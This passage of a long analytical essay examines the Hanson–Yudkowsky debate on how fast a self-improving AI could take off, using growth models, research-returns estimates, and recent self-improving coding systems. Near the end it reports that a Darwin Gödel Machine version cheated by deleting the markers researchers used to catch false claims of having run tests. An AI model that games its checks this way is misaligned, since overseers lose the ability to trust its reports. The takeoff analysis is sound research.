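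People also did not have to supply all the insights. In the path to disaster that worried him most, programmers who only partly understand intelligence build a mind that is duller than they are but much faster. It improves itself to the level of a very clever human and then comes to understand intelligence. He expected the largest jump to come then.

Hanson replied that people can overrate insight as well as underrate it, because "some systems can just be a mass of details". He argued that anyone who relies on powerful insights has to ask how many AI needs and how often researchers find one, and he thought the record was discouraging. Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether a group of a given size could find them in a reasonable time. He was right, but his forecast requires the answer to both questions to be yes.

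In "Wrapping Up" Hanson imagined twenty deep insights, each of which doubles an AI's effectiveness and gives it just enough ability to find the next. Together they would make it about a million times as effective, which he thought was still "nowhere near enough" for the takeover that Yudkowsky described. On Hanson's later estimate of sixty doublings, a takeover would take sixty such insights in a row. In AI research he had seen only endless variations on a few old ideas about architecture, and he asked what evidence there was for a dense series of powerful ones. The closest thing to an answer in Yudkowsky's posts is the evidence from hominid brains, which Yudkowsky offered with reservations.

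### Hanson's case for content

Hanson had set out the alternative in "I Heart Cyc" on 1 December, where he defended the lesson Lenat had drawn from Eurisko. Lenat planned to have knowledge entered into Cyc by hand until the program could read, ask questions and learn for itself, and Hanson found this plausible. Like Yudkowsky's critic of 1998, he thought anybody who admired Eurisko so much should take Lenat's conclusion seriously. He also quoted a 1993 paper by Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha, who wrote that a project can get only so far with architecture, implementation and representation ("empty AIR") before somebody has to supply the content.

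Lenat and Yudkowsky both thought that AI researchers started too many projects from scratch, but Lenat wanted them to accumulate knowledge and Yudkowsky wanted them to accumulate designs. Hanson pointed out that if architecture matters less than people think, an intelligence explosion that begins with a better architecture is less likely.

Yudkowsky replied that Cyc contained almost no knowledge. As a test, he proposed replacing every English word in the program with a meaningless label and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue would play chess as well as before, because it never used the words. Cyc would be left with links between labels, and nobody could tell from them whether a given label had meant "hamburger" or "chair". He added that a person can teach a chimpanzee, whose brain is far more sophisticated than Cyc, to hold up the signs "Paris", "is capital of" and "France" in the right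 order, but cannot explain to it that Paris is the capital of France.

Hanson answered that the test was unfair. A person who heard every word replaced with a random one could not hold a conversation either, although nothing would be wrong with their knowledge. He also observed that computers already did many things that no one could train a chimpanzee to do. He thought nobody knew whether answering encyclopedia questions was the best weak ability to develop first.

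Part of the dispute was about words. Hanson included in "content" anything that helps a mind pay attention to the right patterns, and he thought babies inherit a good deal of it. Yudkowsky agreed, and differed here only in expecting an AI to need much less at the start and to learn the rest. But Hanson thought that principles like Bayes' rule would not take an AI very far, and that it would have to inherit large parts of what humanity has learned.

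Hanson returned to the subject in February 2010 with a parody, "Is the City-ularity Near?". The land in and around New York was worth about $28 trillion in 2006, mostly because of the people it brings together. Hanson imagined geniuses who discover a deep mathematical theory of cities, design a city so good that everybody pays to move there, and use the profits to find better theories and conquer the world. Nobody fears this, he wrote, because a city works well when people get a great many details right. He thought minds too "best improve gradually", because nobody ever knows enough to redesign something with so many interdependent parts.

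The parallel with New York is good as far as the details go, but it misses an advantage that programmers have. They can copy a program, rebuild the copy in an afternoon and discard it if it fails, which nobody can do with a city. This makes large redesigns easier to try in software, though programmers still have to think of a good one.

Yudkowsky also argued that what one AI learns is hard to transfer to another. Even two AIs that run the same code and look at the same apple would form their own concepts of it, each in its own internal language. He pointed out that programmers in 2008 gave a new AI program raw data to learn from and did not buy ready-made thoughts for it. He expected this to continue, so each AI would do its own thinking and could pull ahead of the others by itself.

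### What language models show

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text, and the program that trains it can be very short. nanoGPT, a teaching program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, defines and trains a small version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, in about 600 lines. It relies on a large library of standard mathematical routines, and companies that train models on thousands of chips need much more code, but the method of learning is much the same.

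A new network can do nothing useful until training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its ability. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, over a hundred times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. At two bytes each, they take up 350 gigabytes, more than 450 times the information in the human genome. OpenAI kept the design nearly the same and got a far more capable model by using more weights, data and computation. So the design is compact, as the genome argument would suggest, but the ability is in the learned content, as Hanson expected.

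Hanson and Lenat were wrong about where the content would come from. In a later exchange on a copy of "I Heart Cyc" on Overcoming Bias, one reader asked whether anyone really imagined an AI that would ignore curated databases like Cyc and go straight to Wikipedia, Google Books and the open web. Another quoted Hanson's opinion that AIs able to use Cyc should be feasible well before AIs able to use "random human writings", and answered, "I can't take that for granted." Language models went on to learn mainly from web pages and books, and nobody had to enter the facts by hand.

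The models also show a weakness in Yudkowsky's test of replacing words with labels. A language model receives each word or part of a word as an arbitrary number, so it starts with only meaningless labels. Shuffling the numbers before training would leave the finished model just as good, but shuffling them afterwards would make it produce nonsense, as Hanson said a person would. Links between labels can evidently support a great deal of ability if a system learns enough of them. This counts against *Levels*, the 2002 paper in which Yudkowsky held that a mind needs senses underneath its words and that neural networks were at best useful for getting started. The proposal to run a neural network on a supercomputer, which he ridiculed in 2008, is closer to what worked than anything in *Levels*.

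The content did not work until somebody had the right architecture, which counts in Yudkowsky's favour. Cyc had a huge store of statements and could do little with them. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, in 2017. It was the kind of insight Yudkowsky had in mind, and it was useful for much more than the translation work its inventors had tested it on. But its effects appeared over several years, as companies trained larger and larger models, and every company could use it because it had been published.

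His argument that learned content does not transfer between AIs has held up only in part. Companies still train their own models from scratch, often on much the same web pages, but they also copy finished weights, adapt them to new tasks and train one model on the answers of another.

Self-improvement works differently in a language model than it would in a seed AI. A language model can read and edit the short program that trained it, but its skill at programming is in its weights, which are billions of numbers without comments or variable names. Researchers have traced what some groups of weights do, but nobody can rewrite them as a programmer rewrites a routine.

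Developers have to train a new model to benefit fully from a better training program, so each generation lasts at least as long as a training run, however quickly the existing model generates the changes. Smaller adjustments to a finished model take less time, and models can also help by writing better tools and running experiments.

In 2008 Yudkowsky guessed that a desktop computer of the time, or even one from 1996, might be enough for a mind comparable to a human's, though he called this a "very rough eyeball estimate". Language models do not rule this out. Companies use enormous computers for them because the known method requires it, but a better method might need much less.

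### Whether a core is still missing

In 2021 Yudkowsky debated the question again with Paul Christiano, who researches how to keep AI systems under human control. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky thought that many inventions had depended on finding the "secret sauce". The Wright brothers, for example, built the first aeroplane that flew, not a larger version of one that had failed. Yudkowsky likewise expected that the first AI to transform the world would not be GPT-3 with more weights. He thought GPT-3 had a "weirdly shallow kind of generality", because it covered a wide range of subjects without understanding any of them as deeply as a chimpanzee understands its own.

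Christiano replied that if people can build something impressive, they could usually have built a slightly less impressive version a little earlier. On the comparison with apes, he argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so simple changes that would have made them much better at both could go unused for millions of years. Companies do select their AIs for usefulness, so they would find such changes early and one at a time. Astral Codex Ten illustrated this with a firm that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Sales jump overnight when it finally sets one up, but a firm that cared about profit would already have had one. Yudkowsky agreed that the path of AI should look somewhat different for this reason, but not that it would be smooth.

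GPT-3 is now a poor guide to what language models can do. Its successors write and refine working software, an ability they gained through better training and more computation, without a complete change of method. Christiano's view predicts these gains. Yudkowsky's view is harder to test because it is also consistent with years of steady progress before the missing piece is found.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies the brain for clues about future AI, argued in "Foom & Doom", a pair of essays published in 2025, that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has yet discovered and that language models lack. His main evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as a general learning system. People used it to invent language, farming and science without earlier writings to learn from. He expected that once researchers found the core, they would need very little further work to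 get from a seemingly unimportant program to a superintelligence.

The usual reply to Byrnes is that AI does not seem to need a discovery, because language models have kept improving as developers added data, computation and many modest refinements. That is good evidence about the method in use, but Byrnes was writing about a different one. His own evidence, the cortex, has a similar limit. It shows that a general learning system can grow from a design that fits in the genome, but not that researchers could get such a system to work in a few steps. A human being also needs many years of learning, mostly from other people.

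In 2025 Karpathy described another kind of compact core, a "cognitive core" with only a few billion weights. It would lack most of a large model's encyclopedic knowledge but could still reason and look up facts when needed. If this works, much of what a large model stores is unnecessary for reasoning. But developers commonly make small models capable by training them on the output of much larger ones, so they may have to build the large model first.

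## How the hours and weeks were derived, and what measurements show

Between 1996 and 2008, Yudkowsky gave durations ranging from one hour to four years, but with different start and end points. In the table, a duration is "derived" if he calculated it from stated premises, "assumed" if he adopted it for planning, and "asserted" if he gave it as his opinion.

| Text | Starting point | End point | Duration | Basis |
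|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay, 1996 | AIs that think at human speed take over chip research | Unlimited computing speed | 4 years, or 3 with an 18-month doubling | Derived |
| Reply to Hanson, 1998 | An AI with transhuman scientific and technological ability | The Singularity | 1 hour to 1 year | Asserted |
| *The Plan to Singularity*, 2000 | A superintelligence | Full nanotechnology | 2 hours to 2 weeks | Asserted |
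| *Creating Friendly AI*, 2001, planning table | A self-modifying program, perhaps without general intelligence | Superintelligence | Weeks or hours | Assumed |
| *Levels*, 2002 | Open-ended self-improvement | None given | None given | He wrote "we have no idea" |
| Global Risk chapter, 2006 | An AI as clever as a village idiot | An AI cleverer than Einstein | About a month | An illustration he found implausible |
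| Blog post, 1 December 2008 | "Some point" in the development of AI | An AI far ahead of everything else | Weeks or hours | Asserted |
| Blog post, 9 December 2008 | An AI below human ability | An AI above it | Less than a week | Argued from ignorance |

Yudkowsky calculated only one duration, the longest, and in 1998 he wrote that the scenario behind it "does not describe a plausible situation". He gave no calculation for the best-known duration, "weeks or hours", which comes from the debate that he and Hanson later published as a book. A simple growth model shows what such a calculation would need.

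### A model of growth that feeds on itself

Let *I* stand for an AI's ability, and suppose that the AI does all the work of improving itself. Recent papers on intelligence explosions usually assume, according to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, that the speed of improvement depends on some power of the ability already reached:

dI/dt = c × I^p.

The constant *c* sets the general pace, and the exponent *p* determines how strongly each gain helps with the next. When ability doubles, the speed of improvement is multiplied by 2^p.

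If *p* is exactly 1, an AI that is twice as able improves twice as fast, so every doubling takes the same time, as with money at compound interest. If *p* is below 1, the AI keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. At *p* = 0.5, it takes about 1.4 times as long.

If *p* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. The time until this "blow-up" is the sum of all the short intervals the AI needs to climb from its starting level to infinity, and that sum has a simple value:

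time to blow-up = 1/((p − 1) × g).

Here *g* is the initial growth rate, as a fraction per year. An AI that begins with a doubling time *D* has an initial growth rate of 0.69/*D*, so the formula can also be written as 1.44 × *D*/(*p* − 1). The formula gives a good estimate of when growth becomes too fast for people to follow, although no real ability becomes infinite.

In the 1996 essay, *I* is thinking speed and *p* is 2. AIs that think twice as fast do twice as much research in a month, and Yudkowsky assumed that a given amount of research always raises speed by the same percentage, so the two effects multiply. With a doubling time of two years at the initial research speed, the blow-up comes after 2.9 years. Yudkowsky got four years because he kept the AIs at their old speed until each doubling was complete. The 2.9-year figure assumes they benefit from each gain immediately, so the first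 doubling takes about 17 months.

The equation Yudkowsky mentioned in 2008, dy/dt = e^y, describes the same process. In 2013 he derived it from Moore's law by letting *y* be the subjective time that has passed and e^y the speed of the computers. Speed then grows at a rate equal to its square, so *p* is 2 again. He therefore used the same growth law for both the four-year series and the posts about weeks or hours, and that law can't explain the difference between the two forecasts.

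### What a takeoff of weeks requires

The table shows how long the blow-up takes starting from a two-year doubling time, and how short the first doubling time must be for the blow-up to come within three weeks.

| *p* | Time to blow-up, starting from a two-year doubling time | Starting doubling time needed for three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 29 years | 35 hours |
| 1.5 | 5.8 years | 7 days |
| 2 | 2.9 years | 15 days |
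| 3 | 1.4 years | 29 days |

Stronger feedback alone can't turn years into weeks. To get from a two-year doubling time to a blow-up in three weeks, *p* would have to be about 51, and nobody has proposed a value near that. At that value, an AI that became 1 per cent more able would improve about 65 per cent faster.

A takeoff in weeks is also possible without a blow-up, because the starting pace matters more than the shape of the growth curve. If superintelligence means a thousandfold gain in ability, an AI with *p* = 1 gets there in three weeks by doubling its ability every two days. Even with *p* = 0.5, where each doubling takes longer than the last, three weeks are enough if the first doubling takes under six hours.

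The argument yields "weeks" only if an AI near the human level is already doubling its ability about every two weeks, or faster if the feedback is weaker than in the 1996 essay. Human researchers took about two years to double the power of computers, so the AI would have to improve about fifty times as fast. Yudkowsky expected a sudden change of pace because of unused hardware, a few deep insights, and the speed at which a program can rewrite its own code. Each of these might supply a fiftyfold acceleration, but he did not estimate any of them, so the forecast lacks an initial rate of improvement.

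In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom made the calculation that Yudkowsky had left out. Thorstad examined the result in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022). Bostrom assumed that an AI's design effort grows in proportion to its intelligence, and that each further improvement gets easier in the same proportion. Together these assumptions again give *p* = 2. With a starting doubling time of 18 months, intelligence in his model grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18. By Bostrom's own definitions, this would be a "moderate" takeoff, not a "fast" one of minutes, hours or days.

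### Ideas that get harder to find

The philosopher Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that machines may reach human intelligence, and disputes only the rapid growth that is supposed to follow. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where people catch the easiest fish first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. For computer chips, economists found that research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued only because the industry kept adding researchers and money. Thorstad expects AI research to follow the same pattern because the difficulty lies in the problem, whoever works on it.

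A version of the growth model can take this into account. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* starts from an equation by the economist Charles Jones, in which two numbers govern research. One, λ (lambda), measures how well extra effort adds up. It is 1 if twice as many researchers get twice as much done, and lower if they duplicate each other's work. The other, β (beta), measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When the researchers are themselves programs, and a more efficient program allows more copies to run on the same machines, the exponent becomes

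p = 1 + λ − β.

The feedback therefore leads to a blow-up if λ is greater than β. Difficulty can rise, as long as it rises more slowly than the research force.

Thorstad's figure for chips can be put into this formula. From 1971 to 2014, computing power doubled about 21 times, while the effort needed for a doubling rose eighteenfold, so each doubling took about 14 per cent more effort than the last. With λ at 1, that gives a β of 0.19 and a *p* of about 1.8, and the blow-up would come after 3.6 years instead of 2.9. If extra effort brings less than proportional gains, *p* is lower, but on these data it stays above 1.

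The evidence Thorstad regards as a prime example of declining productivity is therefore compatible with the explosion he rejects. He argues that even a small decline becomes large over many cycles of self-improvement. That is true if the research force stays the same size, but in the process he is discussing, it grows with every cycle. His point is stronger for fields like medicine, where a new drug does little, if anything, to help find the next one, whereas a faster computer might help develop its successor.

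This reply has two weaknesses. The chip industry's growing effort went into factories and equipment as well as research, and faster thinking adds only to the research. Nobody knows whether the rate for chips also holds for the software of a mind.

### More computing and more intelligence

Another objection is that intelligence rises much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Thorstad cites a survey in which Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponential growth in computing power produced no more than linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. He adds that the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

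Chess is the clearest case of exponential improvements in hardware and algorithms producing roughly linear gains in performance. Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from the 1980s onwards and found an almost straight line. On the Elo scale used for these ratings, a lead of 100 points means winning 64 per cent of the time. If research ability behaves like a chess rating, each doubling of computing power adds only a fixed amount to it.

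If the ability to do research grew only with the logarithm of computing power, the model would change more than it does when ideas get harder to find. With no rise in difficulty, growth would still be faster than exponential, but it would no longer become infinite at a finite date. With even the modest rise in difficulty that the chip industry saw, growth would eventually become slower than exponential.

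The straight line in chess depends on the scale, however. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's odds of winning, which increase tenfold with every 400 points. The same record therefore shows linear progress in ratings and exponential progress in odds, and neither scale is obviously the right one. Intelligence has no agreed unit either, so a claim that it will grow linearly or exponentially means little without a specified measure.

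The speed of a takeoff depends on how much faster an AI does AI research, which chess ratings can't measure. Thorstad is right that the burden of proof lies with those who assume that research ability keeps pace with hardware. In chess, better software often mattered more than better machines. Yudkowsky compared Deep Blue, rated about 2,700 on 11.8 billion operations a second, with the later Deep Rybka 3, rated 3,202 on 2.4 billion. But people wrote the improvements, and playing better chess has not yet made any program better at chess programming.

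### Whether one human-level AI is enough

In *Self-improving AI* (2007), the engineer and writer John Storrs Hall asked at what level the feedback starts, which the growth model leaves out. He discussed what AI researchers called the "bootstrap fallacy", the belief that a learning program can keep improving itself without limit. Half a century of attempts had stalled at a low level, with Eurisko and its predecessor AM as the best-known cases.

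Hall saw that people might build an AI as intelligent as themselves that still could not improve without limit. Chimpanzees, similarly, learn a great deal but will never build a chimpanzee-level AI, however long they work on it. He called the ability to improve without limit "universality", by analogy with universal computers, which can run any program if they have enough time and memory.

Hall thought the scientific community was the best evidence that universality is possible. An individual scientist has a limited memory, gets set in his ways and dies, while science as a whole keeps finding new ways of thinking and has shown no limit. A machine that can match one person could in principle match the community by running many copies. But Hall guessed that the average person falls just short of the necessary level. About 1 per cent of people become scientists or engineers, and he put the IQ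 needed for research at about 140. He suggested that a speeded-up AI with an IQ of 100 might just get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 might improve itself in an "exponential takeoff".

He concluded that unlimited feedback needs a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, so any takeoff would be slower than people had imagined. He also expected early human-level AIs to work as secretaries and truck drivers, since automatic programming was one of the least developed parts of the field. That prediction now looks wrong, because programming turned out to be one of language models' strongest skills.

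Hall's argument is a reason to expect the takeoff to start later, but not to expect it to be slower once it starts. He estimated that in 2007 a human-level AI would have needed one of the ten or so fastest computers in the world, so nobody could have run a community of them. Ten years after the first such AI, the same software on a machine of the same price would run a thousand times as fast and could produce a person's lifetime of work in a couple of weeks. If researcher-level AI arrives when computers are already plentiful, its owner can run thousands of copies from the first day, and the community that Hall thought would take time to assemble would exist at once.

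Yampolskiy reports a separate economic argument that Hall made in a 2008 paper. An AI that earns money from useful work might do better to buy improved hardware and software than to improve itself, because it could not compete with companies like Intel. This is a good reason to think early AIs would trade with the rest of the economy, as Hanson expected. The argument no longer applies once an AI is better at designing AIs than the companies it could buy from.

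### Limits of principle

Yampolskiy collected reasons why self-improvement might stop. The best example of a program that stops improving is an optimising compiler working on its own code. He suggested that the first pass might make it 20 per cent faster and the second 3 per cent, with nothing left to gain after a few more passes. The total gain would be about 24 per cent.

Some of the limits he listed come from mathematics. The computer scientist Matt Mahoney proved that a program that rewrites itself *n* times can gain at most about log₂ *n* bits of information. Anyone who has the original program and the number *n* can reproduce the final version by running the process again, so the final version can't contain much more information than those two things. A million rewrites would add at most about twenty bits.

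The theorem limits only what a sealed program can know, and has little bearing on how well it can think. A program that discovers a much faster method may contain no more information than before and still solve problems it could never have finished. The theorem also doesn't apply to information an AI takes in from outside by reading books or running experiments.

Yampolskiy's own attempt to prove impossibility is weaker. He argued that if a program cannot solve a certain problem, it can't rewrite itself into one that can, because the rewriting would be part of its solution. By that reasoning, a student who cannot yet do calculus could never learn it. He counts everything a program may one day be able to do as something it can do now, which leaves out the time it takes to gain an ability, and that time is what a takeoff forecast is about.

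Two practical difficulties matter more for speed. An AI that redesigns itself has to find out whether the new version is better, and nobody knows how to test intelligence above the tester's own level. Most changes also involve trade-offs, such as getting better at chess but worse at poker. Yampolskiy also worried that small errors would pile up from one version to the next, because a bug that does no visible harm is hard to find. An AI can test more carefully to avoid both problems, but then each round takes longer.

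There are physical limits to how much computing a given amount of matter and energy can do, but he did not claim that they are near. Present machines are so far below them that an AI could stop well short and still count as a superintelligence. He thought the question would remain open until somebody found an insurmountable obstacle or built a program that did it.

### Yudkowsky's case in 2013

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky tried to turn the argument with Hanson into a research problem. He distinguished three outcomes by the size of *k*, the multiplication factor from the comparison with Fermi's reactor. In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1. He illustrated this with logarithmic returns, where investing *w* units of work returns only log(*w*). A million units of work would return about 14, and reinvesting those 14 would add a hundred-thousandth of a unit. In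 an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, as in the world economy, and AIs gradually speed up growth. In an "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above 1 and the AI can reinvest its gains quickly, "without the need to build new chip factories first".

He conceded that historical evidence does not support any one of these curves over the others. He contrasted the slow gains of chess programs with those of Intel, whose research spending grew exponentially but whose chips gained power even faster. The number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, but he doubted that the world had changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, and suspected that exponentially growing effort produces roughly constant yearly progress in science. He concluded that there is no "single Grand Growth Rule" and that choosing one of these curves as the model for AI is a matter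 of taste.

Yudkowsky wanted a theory of the causes behind the curves. He recounted asking the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil why a graph of Moore's law continued at the same pace after computers had become a billion times as powerful as a brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligence was what would keep the law going. Yudkowsky thought this was backwards, because Moore's law depends on engineers and faster engineers should speed it up. Neurons send signals at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so he considered a millionfold speed-up of thought physically possible. A mind that fast would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and he did not believe it would still need eighteen months to produce the next generation of chips.

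This is his best explanation of where a short starting doubling time could come from. If research consisted only of thinking, a millionfold speed-up would cut a two-year doubling time to about a minute. He could not say how much of research consists only of thinking.

He also argued that if difficulty rose steeply enough to prevent an explosion, human engineers could never have achieved exponential growth in computing, which they did. This overlooks the growing number of engineers. With a fixed number of researchers, any rise in difficulty makes progress slower than exponential. That includes the mild rise in the chip industry, which is compatible with an explosion under the growth model. His conclusion about chips therefore still holds, but this argument does not support it.

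He expected speed for a different reason than Moore's law. An AI would choose the investment with the highest interest rate, he wrote, and one that returns 1.001 times the stake in an hour is far better than one that returns a hundred times the stake in a year. A gain of 0.1 per cent an hour, reinvested for a year, multiplies the stake more than six thousandfold. An AI would therefore work on its code first, then rent or steal computers, and leave chip factories until last. The comparison assumes that such hourly investments remain available for long enough, which is the point in dispute.

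In this report, Yudkowsky no longer gave "weeks or hours" and wrote that the period between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence "might be months or years, or days or seconds". He kept the claim that an AI either gets stuck or breaks through, with only a narrow border between the two, and remarked in a footnote that the first half of this claim seemed to be coming true. He again relied on the evidence from hominid brains, inferring that a self-improving researcher should do at least as well as natural selection. At most, that evidence supports a *p* above 1. It is not evidence about *g*, because evolution took millions of years.

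### Estimates of the returns to software research

Since 2024, economists and AI researchers have tried to measure the returns directly, mostly for software, because an AI can improve its software without waiting for factories. They usually report *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. In the model, *r* is λ divided by β. If *r* is above 1, so is *p*, and progress would accelerate if AIs did all the research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses *r* for the exponent *p*, so its figures look different from those in other papers.

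If extra effort adds up perfectly, *p* equals 2 − 1/*r*. The 1996 essay assumes that ideas never get harder to find, which corresponds to an infinite *r*. The chip data give an *r* of about 5.

For software, the estimates are much lower and less certain. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, a value at which improvement would slow down. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by the research organisation Forethought, used a central guess of 1.2 for AI software in 2025, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

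| *r* | *p*, if effort adds up perfectly | What happens | Starting doubling time needed for a blow-up in three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.5 | Each doubling takes almost three times as long as the last | None is short enough |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | Each doubling takes about a fifth longer | None is short enough |
| 1.2 | 1.17 | Each doubling takes about 11 per cent less time | 2.4 days |
| 3.6 | 1.72 | Each doubling takes about 40 per cent less time | 10.5 days |

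The range runs from progress that soon fizzles out to something close to the 1996 curve. Even the top of the range gives a takeoff of weeks only if the initial doubling time is very short. Under the central guess, a blow-up takes more than eight times the initial doubling time, so a team whose software efficiency doubled every three months at the start would need a little over two years.

These estimates of *r* rest on past research by people, who got better software partly by having more computers for their experiments. If experiments matter as much as ideas, researchers who think faster without getting more computers will achieve less than the estimates suggest. A more efficient program is also not necessarily more intelligent. Hanson expected efficiency to allow more copies of the same AI to run for the same money, while Yudkowsky thought that better minds would count for far more than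 additional ones. On Yudkowsky's view, the estimates are too low because they leave out the most important kind of improvement.

More data on past growth may not show whether an AI's growth would reach infinity in a finite time, because that depends on how returns behave over the whole course of its improvement, and measurements cover only part of it. If an AI's growth rate rose by 10 percentage points every month, from 10 per cent a month to 20 and then 30, it would grow faster than any exponential but never reach infinity in a finite time. Its first three months would still look as though it were heading there.

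### Waiting for experiments and training runs

The continuous model leaves out the generation time, the length of one round of improvement. In AI development, a round can take seconds for changing the scaffold (the ordinary software around a model), months for designing and training a new model, or decades for replacing the machines that print chips. The quick rounds affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so they are likely to run out of improvements unless the slow rounds continue too.

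For a thousandfold gain in three weeks, the length of a round determines how much each one has to achieve:

| Length of a round | Rounds in three weeks | Gain needed in each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 504 | 1.4 per cent |
| 1 day | 21 | 39 per cent |
| 1 week | 3 | Tenfold |
| 3 months | None completed | Not possible |

An AI that improved by 1.4 per cent an hour for three weeks would need to keep finding changes that it could write, test and install within an hour. Yudkowsky's seed AI could in principle work that way, because it edits its own source code. Language models belong near the bottom of the table because they depend on new training runs.

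The parts of a round that cannot be sped up limit how much faster the whole round can go. Thorstad notes that if nine tenths of a process become instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process runs only ten times as fast. He doubts that anybody could make mining, power supply and factory construction thousands of times faster overnight. The AI Yudkowsky describes avoids these physical steps by working only on software for as long as it can, but the time needed to run experiments on a fixed number of computers would still limit its speed.

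*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes how a takeoff might look if the rounds have a minimum length. AI progress starts at the pace of human research and accelerates as machines take over more of the work and the rounds get shorter. Once the rounds reach their minimum length, progress settles into a new, much faster exponential, then levels off as the AI approaches some limit. Such a takeoff could still be dangerous. If research ran ten times as fast, without accelerating further, the world would get a decade of progress every year. Changes that people would otherwise have had a generation to absorb would arrive in a year or two, which is in the middle range that Yudkowsky thought an AI would pass through only by an unlikely coincidence.

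### Programs that have changed themselves

In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working program that improved itself recursively. By 2025 two well-documented systems did part of what recursive self-improvement requires.

In 2025, Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues presented the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own program. Unlike its namesake, Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, it tests its changes instead of trying to prove that they will help. It keeps an archive of all the versions that still work, picks one, and has it examine its failures and propose a change to its own code. The system then runs the new version on a set of programming tests and adds it to the archive. Because weak versions stay in the archive, the system can return to one that later proves a good starting point.

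In 80 rounds over about two weeks, the system's score on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software faults, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. Its score on a second test, with tasks in several programming languages, rose from 14 to 31 per cent. The improvements included better tools for viewing and editing files, and a step that produced several solutions and chose among them.

The underlying language model, the rules for choosing versions from the archive, and the tests never changed. In Yudkowsky's terms, the agent improved in a way that also made it better at improving itself, because both its job and its self-improvement consist of editing code. But it improved only the outer layer of code around the model, and what it could gain there depended on a model that other people had trained. When the researchers asked the system to stop the agent from falsely claiming to have run its tests, one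 version cheated by removing the markers they used to detect such claims. Forty years earlier, a rule in Eurisko had taken credit for other rules' discoveries in much the same way.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves algorithms, including some that its makers depend on. A person supplies a program and a way of scoring it. Gemini, Google's language model, generates changes to the program, the system scores every variant automatically, and Gemini then works from the best ones. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply certain 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications. The best method previously known for that case dated from 1969 and used 49.

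AlphaEvolve also made one of the calculations used in training Gemini 23 per cent faster, which shortened the whole training run by 1 per cent. This is a feedback loop, since Gemini helped to speed up the training of its successors, but it is weak and slow. At 1 per cent a round, halving the training time would take 69 rounds, and Google DeepMind said each round takes months. People still chose the problems and wrote the scoring programs, and AlphaEvolve can work only on problems where a program can check the answer.

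Both systems confirm the loop that Yudkowsky described, but not the speed he forecast. Gains came quickly when rounds were short, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine's two-week run, but those rounds did not change the underlying model.

### What the laboratories report

AI companies also use their models to build the next ones in their ordinary work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives writing code for new systems and running experiments as examples, and says the leading companies hope to hand over more and more of the job. The figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code it added to its products and systems in May, up from a few per cent at the start of 2025. In September 2026 it added that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI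 research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to ratings made by Anthropic's own models.

The share of work an AI does differs from the speed-up it produces. If an AI did 80 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would go five times as fast. At 26 per cent, it would go about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be smaller, because writing code is only part of research and somebody has to check the AI's code, or larger, if the AI does work that nobody would otherwise have done.

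METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR's figures from January 2026 show the horizon doubling every 89 days since 2024, and later estimates by others put the doubling time closer to four months. If a takeoff started from a four-month doubling time and had the strong feedback of the 1996 essay, the blow-up would be about six months away. With Forethought's central guess for software, it would be nearly three years away. The time horizon is a poor substitute for research ability, because it measures how reliably a model completes long computer tasks of a familiar kind. A model could have an infinite time horizon, meaning that it never failed at such tasks, and still lack the creativity or the ability to learn on the job that research requires.
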